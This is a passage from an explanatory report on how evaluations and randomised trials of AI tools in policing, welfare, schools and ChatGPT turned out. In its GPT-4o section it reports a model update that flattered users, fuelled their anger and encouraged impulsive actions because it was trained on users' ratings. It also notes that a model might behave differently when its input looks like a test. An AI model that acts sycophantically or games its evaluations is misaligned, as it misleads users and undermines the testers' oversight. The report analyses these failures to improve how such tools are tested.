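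Plainfield accidentally ran something close to a silent trial, because its police received Geolitica's crime forecasts and ignored them. Besides the robbery and assault forecasts described in section 1, The Markup checked 10,141 burglary forecasts, which matched 8 of the city's 116 reported burglaries. Across all the types of crime the software covered, its forecasts matched 34 of 336 crimes, or 10%. These counts are generous to the software, because The Markup drew boxes 600 feet across instead of 500 to allow for imprecise addresses.

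Unreported crimes could make the software's forecasts look less accurate than they are, but the software would probably still perform poorly if those crimes were counted. US victims report only about 41% of violent crimes to the police. If the forecasts matched unreported robberies and assaults as often as reported ones, their success rate would rise from 0.6% to about 1.4%.

A planned trial would also have tested a cheap alternative over the same months, such as drawing the same number of boxes around the corners with the most crime the year before. Crime is so concentrated that simple maps can do fairly well. In one Seattle study cited by The Markup, half of reported crime over 14 years occurred on 4.5% of blocks. A few weeks of this comparison might have saved Plainfield part of the $20,500 it agreed to pay for its first year.

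By the time the analysis came out in October 2023, Plainfield had dropped the software, and Geolitica was due to close at the end of the year. SoundThinking, another police technology company, hired Geolitica's engineers and was moving Geolitica's customers to its own patrol product. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought the crime prediction code.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 and took it as far as a live pilot. When residents apply for welfare, caseworkers flag suspicious applications for investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit homes. The city wanted a model to do the flagging, so that it could carry out fewer investigations and find problems in a higher share of them. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender,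 nationality and age.

Before using its welfare fraud model for real decisions, Amsterdam ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This was close to a silent trial, although the applications were not live. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

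How biased the model looked depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, published these figures for the original version:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole group that the model flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of the whole group that it flagged wrongly | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
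| Share with nothing to investigate among those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model was worse for Dutch applicants by the last measure and worse for non-Dutch applicants by the others. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group that the model wrongly flagged.

Meeting that goal rules out meeting some of the others. The figures imply that 40.3% of the non-Dutch applicants and 53.0% of the Dutch ones had nothing to investigate. If the city cut the wrongly flagged share to 15% of each group, the model would still flag about 37% (15 ÷ 0.403) of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, and about 28% (15 ÷ 0.530) of the equivalent Dutch ones. Someone other than the testers has to choose which definition of fairness the model should meet, and the testers can then measure whether it does.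 The difference between the 40.3% and 53.0% figures may be partly an error, since the labels came from caseworkers' past judgements.

To fix the bias in its welfare model, Amsterdam changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that staff had judged worth investigating, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. It did the reverse for all other cases. In tests, the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article from a joint investigation with Lighthouse Reports.

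The live pilot ran from April to August 2023, according to the city, and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The city's two main criteria were whether the model treated applicants without bias and whether it detected problem applications better than caseworkers did. Lighthouse Reports found that it failed both. Investigations increased, but the share that found a problem barely changed. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Some of that may be chance, since a pilot of this size would have produced fairly few wrongful flags in each group.

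The extra investigations probably arose because staff had judged more than half of the training cases worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% in ordinary work. A threshold suited to the training data would therefore flag too many people, and the city could have raised it. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain. Another silent run, with the reweighted model on new applications, might have exposed both problems without affecting anyone.

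According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, the city's final evaluation of the pilot was more favourable. It found that the model seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer people wrongly flagged, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists relied on totals that the city calculated for them, and some of the city's reruns did not reproduce its earlier results, so the disagreement is hard for outsiders to settle.

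The city may not have had a proper comparison group. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which left nothing to compare it with, but according to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed the same applications at the same time. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry may explain the difference, because it describes an enforcement employee checking the label that the model had assigned. Someone who has seen the model's label can catch its mistakes, but their review can't show what caseworkers would have flagged without it. Sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers alone would have given the city a fair comparison from the same months.

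In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. The pilot's manager had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. The city council backed the alderman in April 2024. By then the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

Stopping the pilot was reasonable because its benefits were in doubt and needless investigations hurt people. But no pilot could meet a standard of certainty, and neither could the caseworkers who took the job back. The city's own analysis had found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. A better stopping rule would have set a maximum acceptable gap between groups in wrongful flags and compared the model's gap with the caseworkers'.

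Some objections did not depend on how well the model performed. In March 2022 a council of benefit recipients and their advocates had told the city to abandon the experiment. They thought it disproportionate to process so much personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had far more test data than Amsterdam when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

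OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update was checked before launch: offline tests of skills such as maths and coding, safety tests focused mostly on harm by malicious users, hands-on sessions with expert testers, and an A/B test, which compares users given the new version with users who still have the old one. The offline results looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' reactions.

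An A/B test can provide a good counterfactual and still mislead if it measures the wrong outcome. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk and OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. The A/B test could show which version people preferred, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, but people may well click thumbs-up when told that a reckless plan is brilliant.

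The update had added those same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, so OpenAI was testing the model partly on something it had trained the model to get. High ratings were therefore weak evidence that the update was good for people. OpenAI had also tested many of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they tipped the model into sycophancy.

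OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, offer some early versions to volunteers, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good. The last change is probably the most useful. A sycophancy test should catch sycophancy next time, but an expert tester who can delay a launch might catch a fault that nobody has written a test for. Adding tests also helps less if a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test.

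A trial in Colorado shows why it helps to measure a tool's expected benefit directly. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes how Stanford's RegLab, which Ho directs, worked with the state's labour department to test an AI tool that helped staff gather facts for benefit claims. Staff liked the tool, and results improved on past performance. The researchers had expected it to save time, but it saved none compared with a randomised control group. It may have made decisions more consistent between staff, which could be valuable in itself.

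### Contracts that forbid testing

Sometimes a buyer isn't allowed to run any of these tests. Ho and colleagues describe a prominent, unnamed US law school that nearly signed a generative AI licence that barred it from any "test or review" of the system. The school had AI governance experts on its staff and a standing committee on AI. It got the restriction removed after last-minute negotiations, which suggests that the clause may have been boilerplate that mattered little to the seller. One case doesn't show how common such terms are, but a less careful buyer could easily miss one.

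A hospital bound by a clause like that could not do what the Michigan researchers did with the sepsis model. It would have to rely on the seller's figures, which may come from other hospitals or use a different definition of the illness. Sellers have some legitimate worries, such as losing trade secrets or being harmed when someone publishes a badly designed test. A contract can address these without banning tests, by protecting confidential details and giving the seller time to respond.

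US federal agencies have more protection than private buyers. Standard federal purchasing terms let the government inspect or test what it buys. Guidance from the White House budget office in April 2025 also requires agencies to test high-impact AI in realistic conditions before deployment, and to have contracts that allow regular monitoring and independent evaluation. But the guidance isn't a statute, so a later administration could withdraw it. Ho and colleagues suggest that Congress or the budget office make clauses that forbid testing unenforceable in federal contracts for AI that affects people's rights or safety. They advise private buyers to refuse such clauses and to ask for the seller's test sets and error analyses as part of the purchase.

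Agencies also need to be able to share test results. The 2025 guidance forbids contract terms that stop an agency from "internally disclosing" a seller's testing methods and results. Ho and colleagues want the budget office to make clear that agencies may also share this material with independent evaluators they hire. Even that would not let one agency warn another about a product that had failed its tests, so the next buyer might have to discover the failure itself.

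## What did randomised trials of AI in policing find?

Police departments have run randomised trials of crime forecasts, report-writing software and software that reviews body-camera footage. None of the main forecasting trials showed a clear fall in crime. The report-writing software saved no measurable time, although about half the officers who used it thought it did. Footage review has had the best results so far. Officers in two agencies behaved more professionally, though in different ways in each agency.

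### Forecasts against ordinary maps in Shreveport

In 2012 the police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested a forecasting model they had built. It divided the city into squares 400 feet across and used past crime, disorder calls, juvenile arrests and the season to estimate the chance of at least one property crime in each square over the next month. Maps showed squares with a chance of 40% to 60% in orange and riskier ones in red. RAND, a US research institute, published the results in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment, Final Report* (2014).

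Researchers matched six police districts into pairs and randomly chose one district in each pair to get forecasts. The other three used hot-spot maps, which mark places where crimes have recently clustered. Both groups had overtime money for extra patrols. The trial therefore tested what forecasts add to hot-spot maps, something Atlanta's PredPol pilot could not test.

RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with forecasts. But the trial was so small that it could easily have missed a benefit. With three pairs of districts, the assignment could have come out only eight ways, so even useless forecasts had a 1 in 8 chance of being assigned to the better-performing district in every pair. RAND analysed monthly crime counts, which gives more data points, but the seven months of counts from one district are not fully independent because they share the same commander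 and streets.

The districts also used the forecasts very differently. Commanders were supposed to agree on a strategy at monthly meetings, but the meetings never took place. One command, covering two districts, assigned officers to work only on the forecasts, and they put in 4,062 hours. The other, covering one district, let officers answer routine calls between visits to the marked squares, and they put in 1,172 hours. Monthly hours fell by more than 60% over the trial.

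In the first four months, property crime in the more active command fell by a statistically significant 35% relative to its comparison districts. The fall did not last once the effort faded. RAND thought the strategy deserved another test, but the finding was exploratory and came from two districts. If the fall was real, the extra patrols might have caused it without the forecasts. The marked squares hardly changed from month to month, so commanders may have learned little from them that an ordinary map would not have shown.

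### Algorithm against analyst in Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, reported a better result for the kind of algorithm that PredPol sold. Seismologists use similar models for earthquake aftershocks. The expected rate of crime in box n at time t is:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the box's usual crime rate. Each earlier crime in the box, at time tᵢ, adds risk that fades at a speed set by ω. θ is the average number of follow-on crimes that one crime sets off. The software re-estimated these parameters every day from the previous year's crime reports.

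The trial covered 510 days in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day the algorithm and a crime analyst separately picked 20 boxes per shift, each 150 metres across, and officers received one of the two sets, chosen at random. The two maps looked alike, and neither officers nor commanders knew there was a difference. Randomising days gets around Shreveport's shortage of districts, because the same officers police the same streets under both conditions. However, a patrol might deter a burglar for more than a day, in which case some of the benefit would show up on a day assigned to the other condition and make the two look more alike.

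The algorithm was clearly better than the analysts at predicting where crimes would happen. In the Southwest division, 4.7% of crimes fell in the algorithm's boxes on days when officers were using the analyst's, and 2.1% fell in the analyst's boxes on days when officers were using the algorithm's. In Kent, England, the figures were 9.8% against 6.8% in one division and 6.8% against 4.0% in another. Kent's police never patrolled either set of boxes, so the Kent results are evidence only about accuracy.

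For Los Angeles, Mohler and colleagues reported that patrols using the algorithm cut crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols using the analyst's boxes had no significant effect. They did not get this by comparing crime on the two kinds of day. They fitted a line relating each day's crimes to the minutes that officers spent in the boxes:

crimes that day = division's average + β × patrol minutes

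For the algorithm's boxes, β was −0.00098 (standard error 0.00043). At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, from a base of 58.2 with no patrol, which gives the 7.4% reduction. For the analyst's boxes, β was −0.00047 (standard error 0.00051).

There are two problems with concluding from this that the algorithm did better. First, the trial randomised which boxes officers got, but not how long they spent there. Officers went when they had time to spare, and they presumably had less of it on days with a lot of crime, so β could be negative even if patrols prevented nothing. Second, one β being statistically significant and the other not doesn't show that the two differ. The difference between them is 0.00051, with a standard error of about √(0.00043² + 0.00051²) = 0.00067. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 44% of the time if the two sets of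 boxes worked equally well.

A simple comparison of the randomly assigned days is less favourable to the algorithm. Foothill division had 346 of the targeted crimes on its 62 algorithm days and 347 on its 62 analyst days. Southwest had 981 on its 117 algorithm days and 986 on its 117 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 a day with the algorithm and 8.9 without. When the divisions are weighted by their number of days, crime was about 1% lower on algorithm days. If crimes occur independently, the margin of error is roughly six percentage points either way, so the algorithm might have had a modest benefit or none.

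All five academics among the seven authors, including PredPol's co-founders Mohler and Brantingham, disclosed that they held stock in the company. Their stake matters for choices such as which analysis to put in the abstract, because a researcher with money in the product might lean towards the favourable one. It gives no reason to doubt the crime counts, and the blinding was better than in most police research.

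The algorithm may have saved analysts time. In Los Angeles, they spent one and a half to two hours a day choosing boxes, a task the software did automatically. A department could value that even if crime stayed the same, although Los Angeles has since ended its forecasting programmes.

### Three ways to use a forecast in Philadelphia

Until 2015 nobody had randomised what police do once they have a forecast. Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, took the forecasts of a program called HunchLab as given and tested three responses. They randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five:

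- Officers heard about the forecast squares at roll call and paid attention to them when they could.
- Officers got the same briefing, and a marked police car patrolled the squares for the whole shift.
- Officers got the same briefing, and an unmarked car patrolled the squares.
- Officers worked as usual, without access to the software.

The researchers ran the trial for three months on daytime property crime, then reassigned the districts and ran it for three months on evening violence. For each shift, HunchLab picked three squares per district, each 500 feet across. Police cars could hardly avoid driving through the neighbouring squares, so the researchers counted crimes there too.

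Expected property crime was 31% lower in the districts with marked cars than in the control districts (p = 0.208; 95% interval from 73% lower to 78% higher). Property crime was 11% higher with briefings alone and 13% higher with unmarked cars. Violent crime was also higher in the districts with marked cars than in the control districts. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The paper's abstract overstates the marked-car result by calling it a substantial benefit, though the discussion calls the evidence modest. Over the whole property phase, the five control districts recorded only 68 property crimes in and around the forecast squares. Cutting that by 31% would prevent about 21 crimes, or between one and two a week across five districts, and would use a car in each district for eight hours a day.

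Ratcliffe and colleagues had no financial stake in the vendor, and they stressed that they were not testing the software. They had handicapped it. It had to pick three squares even in quiet districts, and it shuffled its choices slightly because officers in another city had complained that returning to the same place was boring.

| Trial | What chance assigned | Comparator | Effect on crime | Main weakness |
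|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shreveport | Six districts, in pairs | Hot-spot maps, also with overtime patrols | No detectable difference | Few districts and uneven effort |
| Los Angeles | 510 days in three divisions | Boxes chosen by an analyst | About 1% less crime on algorithm days, well within chance | The 7.4% figure relies on patrol time, which nobody randomised |
| Kent | Nothing, as both sets of boxes could be scored on the same days | Boxes chosen by an analyst | Not measured | No patrols used either set |
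| Philadelphia | 20 districts | Usual policing without the software | 31% less property crime with marked cars, not significant | Very few crimes |

These results should not be averaged, because the trials made different comparisons. The trials in Shreveport and Los Angeles tested whether an algorithm chooses better places than a map or an analyst does, when police patrol the chosen places either way. The Philadelphia trial tested whether acting on a forecast is better than policing as usual. A marked car might well deter thieves on any risky block, however the block was chosen. So even a large, certain effect in Philadelphia would not have shown that a department with decent hot-spot maps should buy HunchLab. Testing that would have required another group of districts that sent marked cars to ordinary hot spots.

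### Draft One in Manchester

Axon, the world's largest maker of body cameras, announced Draft One in April 2024. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses a language model to draft the narrative part of a police report. The officer then fills in gaps, corrects mistakes and signs the result. Axon's launch publicity quoted an officer from Fort Collins, Colorado, whose department had cut report-writing time by 82%. That figure came from officers' own estimates, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*.

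The police in Manchester, New Hampshire, agreed to test Draft One before deciding whether to adopt it. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes a pre-registered trial with 85 patrol officers who were willing to take part. The researchers randomly assigned 42 to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. They used timestamps from the records system to measure the time from opening the template to submitting the report for review, for 755 reports. Timestamps measure what the department cares about better than a survey does, but they include time when a report was open and nobody was working on it.

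In the main analysis, reports took 30 minutes less with Draft One, but the 95% interval ran from 107 minutes less to 48 minutes more. The average was unstable because a few reports took extremely long, probably because officers had started them and finished them much later. Adams and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis in several ways.

The most useful version analyses the logarithm of the time, so that a few huge values cannot dominate. In that analysis, reports took about 2% less time with Draft One, with an interval from 20% less to 20% more. This is consistent with a modest saving, but not with a saving of 82%, or with the 50% that Axon was still advertising in October 2026, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026).

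When the researchers excluded the 5% of reports that took longest, the rest took three minutes longer with Draft One, with an interval from four minutes shorter to ten minutes longer. Excluding reports because of how long they took can bias the comparison, since the software might have affected which ones took longest. But the results were similar with different cut-offs and in a difference-in-differences check on 6,084 reports from a full year.

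A likely reason is that the narrative is only part of a police report. Officers also enter details of every victim, witness and suspect, and every piece of property they take. If the narrative took 40% of the time, software that wrote it instantly and perfectly could save at most 40%. Many officers already used templates for common incidents, which would leave less time to save, and checking the draft also takes time.

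Adams told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that the result was "in one agency, about one outcome at one point in time." Manchester tested a version that ran on GPT-4, and today's models are much better. A better model's output should need fewer corrections, but most of the other work will remain unless the model also handles the data entry.

### How many reports a trial needs

Before the trial, Adams and colleagues calculated how many reports they would need to detect a saving of 10 minutes. The department's past reports had taken an average of 54.6 minutes, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary) of 47.18 minutes. For an 80% chance of detecting the saving with the usual 5% significance test, the number of reports in each group is:

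n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 47.18² / 10² ≈ 350

The 1.96 comes from the significance test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The researchers' software gave 351. With 755 reports, they had slightly more than they needed.

However, this formula treats each report as independent, and each officer in the trial wrote about nine. Some officers are quick and others slow, so a ninth report from the same officer adds less information than a first report from somebody new. The usual correction multiplies the required number of reports by:

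1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of reports per officer and ρ is the correlation between reports by the same officer. The smallest saving the trial could reliably detect grows by the square root of the same quantity. The correlations below are illustrative.

| Assumed correlation (ρ) | Reports needed per group to detect 10 minutes | Smallest saving that 755 reports could detect |
|---|---|---|
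| 0 | 350 | 9.6 minutes |
| 0.1 | 620 | 12.9 minutes |
| 0.3 | 1,170 | 17.6 minutes |

At a correlation of 0.1, which is close to what several of the trial's analyses found, detecting a 10-minute saving would take about 140 officers writing nine reports each. Manchester had only 106 patrol officers. It could have run the trial for longer, but each extra report from the same officer adds less information.

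Variation in report-writing times limited the trial's ability to detect a saving more than the clustering did. Including the very long reports, the standard deviation was about 520 minutes, 11 times what the researchers had planned for. The main analysis could reliably detect only a saving of about 111 minutes, which was the entire average writing time for a report in the control group. The case against the 82% figure therefore rests on the follow-up analyses. With the longest 5% of reports excluded, the trial could detect a saving of about 10 minutes, as planned.

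### Why officers thought it was faster

*Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the officers after the trial. Of those who had used Draft One, 48% said it saved them time. But officers in the control group did not differ significantly in their views of the speed, quality or usefulness of AI report writing. Using the tool does not seem to have changed many officers' opinions, so some of the enthusiasm probably existed before they used it.

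On *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast from the US research institute RTI International, Adams attributed officers' belief that the tool saves time to confirmation bias, because overstretched officers want it to save time and have heard that it does. Matthew Barter, the Manchester lieutenant who worked on the trial, told Proof News that editing a draft takes less thought than writing one, which may feel like saving time.

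Some officers in the 48% may have been right, because the average effect would be near zero even if half the officers saved 10 minutes per report and the other half lost 10. A police chief could check for this by comparing each officer's times before and after getting the tool, though with nine reports per officer the results would be very noisy.

Vendors' figures have the same weakness as the survey. Axon told Proof News that Draft One had saved officers 2.2 million minutes over 100,000 reports in its first year, or 22 minutes per report. The accuracy of that figure depends on Axon's estimate of how long the reports would have taken otherwise. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), a paper by the developers of a report-drafting system, gives an almost identical saving of 21.93 minutes, or 42% of the usual time, but this was reported by users rather than measured.

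Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it. EFF, a digital rights group, reports that the deputy chief had hoped it would save significant time but found that it didn't, partly because officers had to review the drafts. Adams said on the podcast that a growing number of agencies using the tool had found the same. These checks are less rigorous than Manchester's trial, but they make it less likely that its result was a fluke.

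The ACLU, a US civil liberties organisation, quotes a summary by Adams of the independent research up to early 2026. Adams cites a study by Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) in which a different AI tool added 18.5 minutes per incident, and one by Rotenstein and colleagues (2026) in which AI note-taking saved clinicians about 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled appointments. The clinicians had chosen to use the tool, so the result may overstate the benefit, but a saving of 3% is believable, and Manchester's trial was far too small to detect one. Adams concluded that no independent evaluation supports the claims vendors are making to police departments.

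Departments are still adopting these tools. KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) describes a small but growing number doing so in Michigan. Some departments may never have to decide whether the software is worth its price. An assistant police chief in Kennewick, Washington, told Proof News that a new Axon contract would have cost about the same with or without the AI features. His department had not yet turned them on.

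### Whether the reports were better

A department might reasonably buy Draft One for better reports even if it saved no time. Supervisors in the Manchester survey said that quality and completeness had improved, but they may have known which officers had the tool. Adams and his co-authors therefore asked 92 reviewers who did not know this to rate 80 reports from the trial. Officers had written 20 of them with Draft One. The reviewers were of sergeant's rank or above and had an average of almost 22 years' experience of approving reports.

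The reviewers rated the AI-assisted reports no better overall than those written without AI, and significantly worse on accuracy (p = 0.038). Adams estimates that using AI would move a report from the 50th percentile for accuracy to about the 36th. Reviewers would have approved about 22% of reports at first reading, with or without AI. They guessed which reports had used AI no more accurately than chance.

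The accuracy result is worrying but fragile. Even if Draft One made no difference, testing six aspects of quality would give about a 26% chance of at least one significant result, assuming the six are independent. The researchers report a p-value of 0.031 for all six estimates being negative. That figure also assumes independence, but a reviewer who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several aspects at once. The ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed to a reader. Counting its actual errors would require checking it against the footage.

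Draft One works from the audio, so the draft leaves out anything the officer saw but nobody mentioned, unless the officer adds it. Reviewers rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete in this respect but approved them just as often, so departments may not be able to rely on supervisors to catch such gaps.

It is also hard to study how carefully officers edit the drafts. EFF found that when an officer copied the text into a report and closed the window, the original draft disappeared. Without it, a researcher or a defence lawyer cannot tell which words came from the software.

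### AI review of body-camera footage

Researchers in Washington, DC, tested body cameras themselves by randomly assigning 2,224 officers to wear them or not. They found no meaningful effect on how often officers used force or received complaints. If officers without cameras often attended incidents alongside officers who had them, the trial would have understated the effect. Another possible explanation is that departments review only a small fraction of their footage, so officers have little reason to think anyone will watch theirs.

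Truleo, a company whose software analyses the language in body-camera recordings, offers a way to review all of the footage. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports two pre-registered randomised trials of this kind of review. They took place at the police department in Aurora, Colorado, and the sheriff's office in Richland County, South Carolina, according to WBHM's *Human reviewers can’t keep up with police bodycam videos*. In Aurora, which was under a consent decree (a court-enforced agreement to reform), officers had significantly fewer encounters that fell below professional standards. In Richland County, which had no such outside oversight, officers had more highly professional encounters.

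In Aurora, incidents of profanity, insults, threats and other inappropriate language fell by 57% among 220 officers over six months, according to The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras*. Both agencies' results are good, but they differ. The researchers attribute the difference to the agencies' circumstances, and a department under court supervision may well concentrate on reducing bad behaviour. This explanation is plausible, but it is still a guess, because there are only two agencies and they differ in many other ways. A department thinking of buying the software can't be confident which benefit it would get.

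A smaller study in Arizona was less conclusive. *AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* describes a six-month trial that randomised officers in two departments, Apache Junction and Casa Grande. The departments had just under 100 officers in total, according to Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?*. Officers whose footage Truleo reviewed had more encounters that were highly professional, but the difference was not statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction. It also fell in some analyses that combined the two departments, but those results were sensitive to corrections for the number of outcomes tested.

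In the Arizona trial, Truleo's own software scored how professional each encounter was. Officers who know that software is listening for swearing may swear less without treating people any better, much as a model trained on users' ratings can learn to give answers that please them. *Artificial intelligence in police research* compared AI ratings of body-camera footage with the judgements of trained human observers and found only partial agreement. Complaints and use of force are harder to game but much rarer, so a trial needs far more officers to detect a change. The Washington trial had 2,224 officers, about ten times as many as the Aurora trial.

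Aurora's police did not wait for the evidence. They had stopped using the software months before the results came out.

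## What did evaluations of risk scores for people find?

Police, schools, courts and child protection agencies use software that ranks people by risk. An official decides what to do about someone with a high score, and can usually ignore the score. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and machine*, reviewed the research on courts and concluded that these tools have so far changed judges' decisions before trial and at sentencing only modestly, if at all. Studies in policing and schools have also found little evidence of a benefit. The main exception is a child protection trial in Colorado, where giving staff a risk score seems to have reduced injuries to children.

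### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In 2013 the Chicago police began a pilot to prevent gun violence by identifying the people most likely to be involved in it. The Illinois Institute of Technology built a model that used records of who had been arrested together. A person's score rose with each time they had been arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim, or with someone who had been arrested with such a victim. In March 2013 the department sent district commanders the Strategic Subject List, which had 426 names.

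Headquarters left commanders to decide what to do about the people on the list. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) observed 48 of the commanders' presentations at performance meetings for RAND's evaluation, *Predictions put into practice*, and in 69% of them nobody mentioned the list. Most commanders just wanted officers to make contact with listed people, at home or when they came across them. Only one of the 22 districts made formal visits with a non-profit that could arrange services.

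The department was unwilling to randomise. It had planned to list the top 20 people in each district and everyone above a fixed score, which would have suited a regression discontinuity, but staff then changed the list by hand, so Saunders and her co-authors used matching instead. They compared listed people with others who had similar scores, ages and arrest records, and adjusted for the remaining differences. The intervals below are calculated from their standard errors.

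| Outcome over the next year | Likelihood for listed people relative to similar unlisted people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.37 to 1.75 |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | 0.28 to 3.9 |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.24 to 6.7 |
| Arrest for a murder | 1.57 | 0.64 to 3.9 |

The study did not find that the list protected anyone, but it could easily have missed a real benefit. Its figures for shooting victims are compatible with anything from a fall of more than half to a rise of three-quarters.

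The higher rate of arrests for shootings is based on nine arrests of listed people and five in the matched group. The researchers tested five outcomes. If those were independent and the list had no effect, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about 7%. Police told the researchers that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting, which would explain the increase. Since an arrest is not a conviction, the data can't show whether the list helped officers find the right people or just drew suspicion to the people on it.

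Homicides across the city fell by about four a month after the list came out, a statistically significant drop. But the researchers found drops at least as large when they ran placebo tests with false start dates in the previous six months, so the decline had started earlier. The list also could hardly have changed the citywide figure, because 402 of the next year's 405 homicide victims were not on it.

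The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy labels the study "Rigorous; No evidence of effect" in the *Individuals* category of its policing matrix. The label does not mention the extra arrests.

### From 426 names to 400,000 scores

The programme grew much larger after the pilot. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The department now scored everyone it had arrested in the previous four years, with or without a history of violence, so a driver arrested for speeding could have a score. The model was supposed to predict victims as well as offenders, but gunshot victims with no arrests had no score.

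Nobody evaluated versions 2 to 5 of the model. When RAND published its evaluation of version 1, the department said it was already using version 5. The developers reported that 29% of the top 400 people on a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That would be a big improvement in prediction, but it doesn't show whether the department prevented any violence.

The same score could also lead to very different actions. The department used it to help choose people for a social services programme, and district commanders may have used it to select repeat offenders for tougher prosecution. From 2015, officers mentioned scores in arrest reports. An evaluation could therefore find no average effect of a high score even if the programme helped some people and harmed others.

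Some officers misunderstood what the score meant. One district commander estimated that 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, but 16% were confirmed gang members in the department's own data. The scores were also out of date because the department did not update them between August 2016 and January 2019.

The department received $3.8 million in federal grants to develop the models. It ended the programme on 1 November 2019, just after the grant period ended, and had no plan to continue without its university partner. The inspector general recommended that it remove the old scores from its databases and check whether officers' other methods of identifying people at risk were any more accurate. The second recommendation matters because officers still make predictions after a poor score is withdrawn.

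### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin had a much more accurate score. From 2012 to 2023 its education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which used more than 40 characteristics to estimate each middle school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. Schools could log on to see each pupil's score and a label of low, moderate or high risk.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, checked the predictions for about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high risk. The predictions had an AUC of 0.80.

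The researchers used a regression discontinuity to test whether the labels helped. The department gave a high-risk label to pupils whose score plus a margin of error, usually about 0.03, was below 0.785. A pupil who scored 0.754 would typically get a high-risk label and one who scored 0.756 a moderate-risk label, although the two were almost equally likely to graduate. Among pupils within 0.01 of the cut-off, in districts that logged on at least once a year, a high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% interval −2 to 11.6). Moving from a low-risk to a moderate-risk label had an estimated effect of 2.2 points. Neither estimate was statistically significant.

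An effect of 4.8 points would be valuable, because it is about the difference in graduation rate between a school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But the study had little chance of confirming it. The interval implies a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the study would have 80% power only for an effect of about 10 points or more. Since 17% of moderate-risk pupils failed to graduate on time, the study could reliably detect a label's effect only if the label prevented more than half of those failures.

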